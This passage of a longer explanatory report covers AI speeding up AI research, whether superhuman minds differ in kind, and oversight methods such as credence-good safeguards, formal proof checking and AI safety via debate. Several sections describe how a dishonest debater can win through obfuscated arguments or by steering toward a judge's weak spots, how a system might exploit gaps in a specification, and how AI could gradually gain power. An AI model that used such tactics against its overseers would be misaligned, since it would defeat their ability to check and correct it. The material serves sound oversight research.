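AI models might also improve results by speeding up the research that produces the next models, as I. J. Good imagined in 1965. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

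METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

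The estimate is sensitive to METR's method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two possible reasons for this lower figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas a lot of research work has no clear answer.

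Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI, so outsiders have to take that attribution on trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report.

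Doubling the pace of progress probably took far more than double the research effort. Cotra's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) starts from the fact that a model's capabilities depend on both better methods and the amount of computation used in training. If the two normally contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If those two matter equally and the computation stays fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour (3²). Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess is that AI has multiplied researchers' labour by ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

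By Cotra's figures, returns to research labour diminish steeply, with ten times the labour bringing only twice the progress. The pace of progress can still keep rising if AI adds labour faster than the returns fall. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

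METR's result is weaker evidence about ability than the mathematical proofs are. A company could speed up its research with cleverer models, but also with a larger number of merely competent ones that write code and run experiments around the clock.

### Productivity and profits

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

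Gains in the wider economy are much harder to find. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37 percent.

These figures depend as much on adoption as on ability. Suppose AI makes people 50 percent faster at a tenth of an economy's work and changes nothing else. Output per hour then rises by about 3 percent. If AI did that tenth instantly, output per hour would rise by only 11 percent. A much more capable model would therefore add little to national productivity until people used it for more of their work. McKinsey's 37 percent could also stay flat while profits from AI grew, since a company that reports a small effect counts the same as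 one that reports a huge one. Further gains may be hidden because competition leads companies to pass them on to customers as lower prices.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster, but it too measures adoption. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total's growth rate would rise even if neither company's did.

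## Whether differences at the top are differences in kind

AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They may have done it by thinking much as mathematicians do, only faster and with fewer mistakes, or by using ideas that no mathematician could have had. Two minds differ in kind if one can do or grasp something that the other cannot, however fast it works or however much help it gets. More time, more colleagues or better tools can let an overseer who is merely slower than an AI system catch up, but they would not help an overseer who cannot form the necessary concepts.

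### Producing, understanding and recognising

People regularly use results that they could not have produced, and they can often check a result that they don't understand. A qualitative difference therefore has three separate tests: whether the weaker mind could produce the result, however long it took, whether it could understand the result when taught, and whether it could recognise that the result is right.

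The gap between a chess novice and a master is large, but it is a difference of degree if the tests are whether the novice can learn the skill, follow the master's explanations and recognise the better result. A novice cannot find a master's moves, and thinking for longer helps little. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 1.5 million sequences. At one per second that takes 17 days, and looking four moves ahead at the same rate takes 71,000 years. But novices can learn patterns that spare them most of this work, as every master once did. A master can also explain a move by playing out what would have happened without it. The novice may not recognise a quiet move as a good one when it is played, but can see who wins the game.

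The mathematician John von Neumann's colleagues read his papers, taught them and sometimes improved on them, although he struck even brilliant colleagues as different in kind. The Nobel-winning physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether such a brain belonged to a species superior to man. Others later found simpler proofs of von Neumann's minimax theorem, the founding result of game theory. In 1930, after hearing Kurt Gödel announce that arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute, von Neumann worked out within weeks that such a system also cannot prove its own consistency, but when he wrote to Gödel, Gödel already had the result. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), adds that the Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years with von Neumann working on it.

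The difference between a human and a chimpanzee looks like one of kind. No chimpanzee has proved a theorem, and nobody thinks more time would help. Teaching doesn't help much either. At Kyoto University, Tetsuro Matsuzawa and colleagues taught a chimpanzee called Ai to match the numerals 1 to 9 to groups of objects. Each new numeral took her about as much training as the one before, whereas a child who has learned the first few soon sees how counting goes on. A chimpanzee can recognise some human successes, such as opening a box to get the food inside, but it cannot recognise that a proof is right or that a vaccine works. The result of the recognition test therefore depends on the task as well as on the two minds.

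### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms that a mind far beyond ours could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

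Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, only quality superintelligence differs from people in kind. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day, but people could do the same work in a thousand years. Bostrom thinks that a quality superintelligence could solve problems that the other two forms could not, for all practical purposes, solve directly. He also thinks that each form could eventually build the others, so the distinction would matter less in the long run.

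Even among people, greater numbers do not fully make up for lower ability. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won, but it took him 62 moves over four months.

Today's AI systems are fast and run in many copies, so they already have some of the advantages of Bostrom's first two forms of superintelligence. A superhuman result from such a system does not by itself establish a difference in kind, because it could come from more hours of ordinary thought.

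### The case for differences in kind

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they mostly compare themselves with one another. They imagine a line that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On a line that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he puts the two almost side by side, with a lot of empty space beyond them.

His reason is that people share one brain design. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, also from 2008, he explains that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a complex organ cannot depend on rare genes. If a new mental faculty required six genes, and one person in ten carried each of them, only one person in a million would have all six. Evolution can refine a faculty only when nearly everybody has the genes it requires. Einstein therefore had no mental faculty that other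 people lack, and his brain differed from theirs in small adjustments. A machine with a different design could differ from people by much more.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that human minds are incapable of solving some problems. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so it would be odd if people could grasp everything. McGinn's candidate for a theory closed to people is the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. People are acquainted with consciousness only through introspection and with the brain only through the senses, and he thinks neither can provide the concept that would link the two. The link itself is natural, in his view, and a different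 kind of mind might find it obvious.

Whether differences at the top are differences in kind is hard to test, because a problem humans cannot solve looks just like one they have not solved yet. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years. Had it remained open, someone could have argued that a proof needed concepts beyond human reach, but the proof that AI found seems to use familiar ones.

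### Whether people could understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, denies that any problem is closed to us in McGinn's sense. He calls people universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He argues partly from the fact that a general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If a superhuman mind is a computation, then a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of it. The superhuman mind's only advantages would be speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers.

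Deutsch can accept that apes and humans differ in kind, because he thinks humans became universal and apes did not. He also thinks nothing can be more than universal, so that jump cannot happen again.

A person could in principle carry out an AI model's computations by hand, but it would take far too long. The kind of chip that runs AI models performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. Even then, the person might not understand the result. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980, when he imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language.

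Deutsch could reply that people would learn the machine's explanation rather than copy its arithmetic, but learning also takes time and memory. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold only about four items in mind at once, but they get around this limit by packing several ideas into one. Someone who has mastered the idea of a prime number no longer has to think about division whenever primes come up. If every explanation can be packed in this way, patient people could learn them all. But logicians have shown that for any fixed set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, so some truths may have no explanation that a person could learn in a lifetime.

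Deutsch may still be right about what people could understand given unlimited time. But for an overseer who has until Friday to approve a plan, a large enough difference in degree has the same effect as a difference in kind.

### How small differences come to look like large ones

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task, as in the earlier example of a 100-step proof, and can then look like differences in kind. The table shows how often two people would finish a task if every step had to be right and each person's mistakes were independent of one another.

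| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If one person gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time and another 99% of the time, and any error fails the task, an observer would barely notice which of them was better on a ten-step task. On a thousand-step task, the first succeeds more than a third of the time and the second about once in 23,000 attempts, so the observer would conclude that the second person couldn't do it.

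The weaker of the two can still catch up by checking her work. If she reviews each step and catches nine mistakes in ten, her error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the same as the stronger person's. This works if her mistakes are slips. If she gets a step wrong because she lacks a concept, she will get it wrong again on every review, and one such step will make her fail every time. To find out which problem she has, someone could give her more time, or explain the step and see whether she can then do similar ones.

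### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

DeepMind researchers have tried this kind of explanation with some of the world's best chess players. DeepMind's chess program, AlphaZero, had learned without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and then to teach those ideas to the players.

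While AlphaZero's network considers a position, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of all such lists. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for the simplest direction *v* that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each move, where z⁺ is the network's state along the preferred line and z⁻ its state along a rejected one. Such a direction stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives do not. (They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.)

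To find which directions were useful for teaching, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a single concept. Before this training, the earlier version chose the same move as the finished program less than a fifth of the time. They kept a concept only if the earlier version then did better on new positions of the same type, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because positions from human games could account for those concepts as well as positions from AlphaZero's games could.

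In one example of a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would press the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without labels or explanations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

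| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their overall score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent, an improvement that chance would produce only a few times in a hundred. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. One of them called a solution a very nice idea that was hard to spot. Evidently people could learn from examples alone some of what AlphaZero had discovered, and could appreciate it when they saw it.

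The experiment had no comparison group that saw other AlphaZero games, so, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers' method of choosing concepts also limits what the result shows. Many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Others may have been real knowledge that even a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, and the experiment does not show how many. The players were also among the best in the world, and even they missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson.

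Other studies give mixed evidence on how much chess networks' ideas differ from human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human concepts and those the program had developed by itself. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. Guessing would score 50 percent on a yes-or-no question. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people have never had, or familiar ideas in a form that the researchers' method could not detect.

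### Working through proofs that AI found

Mathematicians now have to learn in a similar way, but with no teacher to select the material. The proofs so far range from one that specialists understood quickly to one that nobody has read.

The quick one settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it, however many inputs there are. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Claude model to obtain a proof that, in such a polynomial of degree *d*, some input has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

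Aaronson (2026) described the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, a few days after the company announced it. By then, specialists had understood the proof, and four of them had written an exposition of it. Aaronson had not yet understood it himself, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. If so, the model was some years of work ahead of human experts, and they could still follow and check its proof.

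The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much harder to follow. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is impractical to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career trying to prove it, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. According to her husband's account in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the central construction "some alien craziness" and thought the paper impossible to read without AI help.

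But many of her complaints were about bad writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and scattered its claims across many pages. When she asked a chatbot to state precisely what one component achieved, it assembled a reasonable answer from all over the text. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and expected to learn a lot from this one. She was an expert a few hours into a difficult paper, so her remarks are weak evidence that the ideas are beyond her.

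The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Levent Alpöge released it as 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, with no paper to explain it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said a written version would be about 60,000 pages long. At ten minutes a page, a mathematician reading eight hours a day would need 1,250 working days, or about five years, to finish it, and might well have forgotten the beginning by then.

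Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library confirmed the proof within a day, but the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Mathematicians can therefore recognise that the proof is right without understanding it. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that a real proof must give people insight, so they would not call this one a proof. Even so, people know that the theorem is true because a machine has checked it.

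On a smaller scale, too, people can trust a result before they understand it. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that a player's chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows, but he could not show that it falls exponentially. OpenAI later released a proof that it does. Yuen had not yet studied the argument when he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed it was correct, partly because there was reportedly a Lean version.

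None of this makes the Riemann proof unintelligible in principle. Alpöge bets that most of its length is unnecessary. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in it. He compares the proof to Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than any person could. Landymore mentions a mathematician who says that, after more than ten years' work, he has his own proof of under 1,000 pages. If that proof is correct, a human could produce the result too.

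Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects people to take years to distil the ideas, because they can work only "at biological speeds". Models produce new proofs much faster than that. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, within days of the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. The conjecture says that the permanent of a table of numbers is far harder to compute than a similar function, the determinant. Mathematicians could fall further and further behind even if they could understand each proof on its own.

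### From human differences to superhuman ones

People who expect a superhuman machine to achieve far more than any person often argue from differences among people. Children in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability went on to earn more doctorates than those in the top 1 in 100, so they expect a machine with still more ability to achieve even more. Sceptics also argue from human evidence, reasoning that because clever people don't run the world, a cleverer machine wouldn't either.

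Both arguments assume that a pattern observed among people continues outside the human range. The table shows three invented relationships between ability and achievement: 3 tanh(x/6), x/2 and 3 sinh(x/6), where *x* is ability in standard deviations from the average. All three have a slope of one half at the average.

| Ability (SDs above average) | Flattening | Straight | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
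| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 10 | 42 |

At three standard deviations, the curves are less than 0.2 apart. People of equal ability would typically differ by about 0.9, so a researcher would need a large sample to tell which curve was right. At 20 standard deviations, far past the end of the IQ scale, one curve is 14 times as high as another.

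If Yudkowsky is right that the whole human range is narrow, we can learn little from human data about what lies beyond it. That would equally weaken the sceptics' argument from the modest success of clever people and any argument for superhuman achievement based on von Neumann or gifted children.

Grace doubts that the range of human ability is so narrow. In chess, she puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the difference between an amateur and someone who moves at random at between 400 and 2,800. By that measure, people cover a large part of the scale. The best engines are only about 700 points above Carlsen's peak, roughly a third of the human spread. Her figures are partly guesses from an online forum, and much of the spread among players comes from practice. In arithmetic, by contrast, the fastest and slowest people are practically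 equal compared with a computer.

It is also unclear whether machines have more of the same ability that varies among people. Gifted children do better than their classmates on many kinds of task, but their brains have the same design and run at similar speeds. AI systems differ from people in design, speed, memory and the number of copies that can run, and they can be superhuman at one task and mediocre at another. A study of human differences holds most of those things constant, so it cannot show what changing them would do.

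The difference between chimpanzees and humans is larger, and Yudkowsky takes it as evidence that modest changes to a brain can have enormous effects. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Grace points out that some of the changes may have helped mainly with communication, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. An AI system that has learned from human writing already has most of that benefit, so it might not get a comparable boost from passing human level.

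Her larger doubt is whether ability brings an overwhelming advantage at all. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ, which is an advantage but not an overwhelming one. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh them.

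The income figures share the weakness of all evidence from the human range, and the elephant comparison is a poor guide to what happens when one species plans against another, since people decide whether elephants live or die. But the comparison raises a fair question about how humans came to dominate other animals. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge that millions of other people gathered and shared. If individual intelligence adds only a little to that knowledge, a machine somewhat cleverer than any person would also add only a little, and it should not be able to invent better weapons than a hundred thousand people working together.

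This argument works best where many people can divide the labour. In a 2022 footnote, Grace describes an exception. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, even if they all work together. The first AI system to solve one would then surpass the whole of society while only slightly surpassing its best member. Since then, a single AI agent has come close to her example by solving problems on which whole research communities had been stuck.

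Running a company or an army requires other people's cooperation, unlike proving a theorem. Grace argues that an AI system's power would depend heavily on what people allowed it to own, decide and control. She expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another, so she thinks they could still gain power gradually if people kept giving them more to do.

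## How an overseer can judge work it could not have done

People routinely supervise experts who know far more than they do. Patients choose surgeons, clients instruct lawyers, and company boards dismiss chief executives whose jobs no board member could do. They can judge some of the results, since a patient knows whether her knee still hurts. But a driver whose car runs well after a repair can't tell whether it needed the new part on the bill. Economists call such a service a credence good, because even afterwards the buyer has to take the expert's word for its quality.

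A taxi ride in an unfamiliar city is also a credence good. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues sent assistants on 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Passengers who also seemed not to know the fare rules were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. Drivers tended to cheat in the ways passengers seemed least able to notice, so an overseer who understands only part of a task may get honest work only on that part.

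In *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter deliberately caused a fault in computers and took them to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70 when the customer didn't mention insurance and more than 80 percent higher when the customer said an insurer would pay, mostly because shops fitted unnecessary parts and charged for too many hours. Both groups appeared to know equally little about computers. The shops presumably charged uninsured customers less because they expected those customers to care about the price, so even an ignorant overseer has some influence if the expert expects questions.

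### Liability, second opinions and competition

Societies have several ways to keep experts honest that don't require customers to understand medicine or mechanics. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compared some of them in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Only the sellers knew whether a buyer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment. Liability, which obliged sellers to provide a treatment that solved the problem, made the most difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect.

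Liability can work even if the buyer understands nothing, as long as somebody eventually recognises the failure and can trace it to the seller. It does little to deter a seller with nothing to lose. An AI system has no savings or professional licence, so a court would have to hold its developer or user liable. Whoever was liable would then have a strong reason to supervise the system well, but would still have to work out how.

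Second opinions also help. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and more than a quarter of them recommended some. If one dentist in four recommends unnecessary treatment, and dentists err independently, two in a row will do so only one time in sixteen. Even a patient who knows no dentistry can tell that at least one of two conflicting recommendations is wrong. A second copy of the same AI model is a poorer source of second opinions, because it will tend to repeat the first copy's mistakes. In the Swiss study, the density of dentists in an area had no significant effect on unnecessary recommendations, which is another reason not to expect much from competition alone.

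### Why checking can be easier than producing

An overseer doesn't need a second expert if she can check the work herself, and for some tasks checking takes far less ability than doing the work. For example, someone who tried the prime numbers in order would need 23 divisions to find that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. A person with a pencil could confirm that two 300-digit numbers multiply to a given 600-digit number by doing about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which would take 25 hours at one a second, plus time for the additions. No publicly known method lets ordinary computers find two such factors in a reasonable time.

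Sudoku is a more familiar example. A grid may take hours to fill in, but a child can confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. The check is just as reliable if a superintelligence filled in the grid.

Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of problem. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make checking easier than solving for those problems, but nobody has proved it.

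Checking is often much harder when the claim is that something is the best possible or doesn't exist. A delivery driver can easily confirm that a route with 20 stops is shorter than 100 kilometres. To confirm that no shorter route exists, she would have to rule out more than a billion billion alternatives. There are faster methods than trying them all, but nobody knows one that stays fast as the number of stops grows. Similarly, it is much easier for a reviewer to confirm that a particular attack breaks into a computer system than to confirm that no attack will.

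### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, which makes it checkable in the way a Sudoku grid is. Lean, a program that checks such proofs, accepts one only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. A small part of the program, called the kernel, makes the final check. It needs no mathematical insight, so it can check a proof by someone far cleverer than its programmers.

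People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. In the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because the true answer is not a natural number, so (3 − 5) + 5 is 5 and not 3. A theorem that involves subtraction can therefore have a valid proof and yet be false as an ordinary reader would understand it. Fortunately, a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines of Lean, on top of standard definitions, while the proof takes 17.4 million lines.

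Programmers can use the same technique to prove that software meets a specification, but they can easily leave something out of the specification. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order. A program that discards the data and returns an empty list satisfies it, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but nobody could write down everything that matters in a hospital's scheduling system. A system under pressure to satisfy the specification may well find what the programmers forgot.

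### Questioning a prover one does not trust

An overseer can also learn from an untrusted expert by asking questions. In the 1980s the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a woman says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She can always tell whether he swapped them if the colours differ, but otherwise she can only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

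In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking random questions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP. Shamir's method requires turning the problem into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as whether a business plan is wise, where the final test is a person's judgement.

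Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is an attempt to get similar power from a human verifier. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. Both systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. After training, people can use the systems' answers without holding debates.

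Irving and his co-authors illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the two systems, says that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. Alice must then say how many are in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob, the opposing system, points to it. Alice splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests. If Alice had given correct figures throughout, Bob would have had no error to point to.

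The theorem in Irving and colleagues' paper generalises this example. For any problem in PSPACE, it is possible to choose a judge that runs in polynomial time so that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. Optimal play means that Alice can win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the statements in order, and *H* is the judge's verdict. In words, Alice can say something such that, whatever Bob replies, she can say something further, and so on until the judge rules for her. The table shows how the same judge can settle harder questions with more help.

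| What the AI systems do | What the judge does | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Answers the question alone | P |
| One system proposes a solution | Checks the solution | NP |
| Two systems debate | Rules on the finished debate | PSPACE |

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with as much computing power as they need, and that the judge is an algorithm rather than a human. Irving and his co-authors therefore call the result an analogy. With human judges, the method depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a particular setting.

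Human judges also make mistakes. In a debate like the one about primes, the judge rules on just one small claim at the end, so a judge who misjudges 5 percent of small claims at random would get about 5 percent of debates wrong, however long the full argument is. But a skilled liar would steer the debate towards the kinds of claim that the judge most often gets wrong.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

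The assumption of unlimited computing power causes a more serious problem. Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes, and Alice falsely says that *x* is prime. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor of *x*. At least one of these ten claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which without factoring *x*, which is impractical. Whichever range Bob challenges, Alice can split it into ten more, so Bob will almost certainly lose even though he is right.

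The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments with debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates designed so that an honest system can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar that uses exponentially more. But a debater has to write out its whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

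Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing Bob's task. Alice still splits a claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives the probability that each is true instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Alice gains if later rounds move the figure in the predicted direction and loses if they move it the other way, by an amount that depends on how far off Bob was.

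If exactly one of the ten ranges in the example contains a factor, Bob can be certain that one of Alice's ten claims is false and still give each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either. If Alice picks a claim at random and always says that Bob's figure is too low, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, for an average of zero. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, who can gain on average only by knowing something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities with a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's own.

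An honest Alice has a harder time under these rules, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. Alice can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each of its parts has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and Alice argues that most studies support it. If a quarter of the eight are wrong, the count becomes six against six and there is no majority. A 25 percent chance of error in each supporting study can therefore make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. If the conclusion needed all twelve of twelve studies to be right, *ρ* would be 12.

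The guarantee is weak when *ρ* is large or the debate is deep. With *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). For three levels, that is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 but 1/20,736 when *ρ* is 12, which may be too small for training to detect. The limit on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

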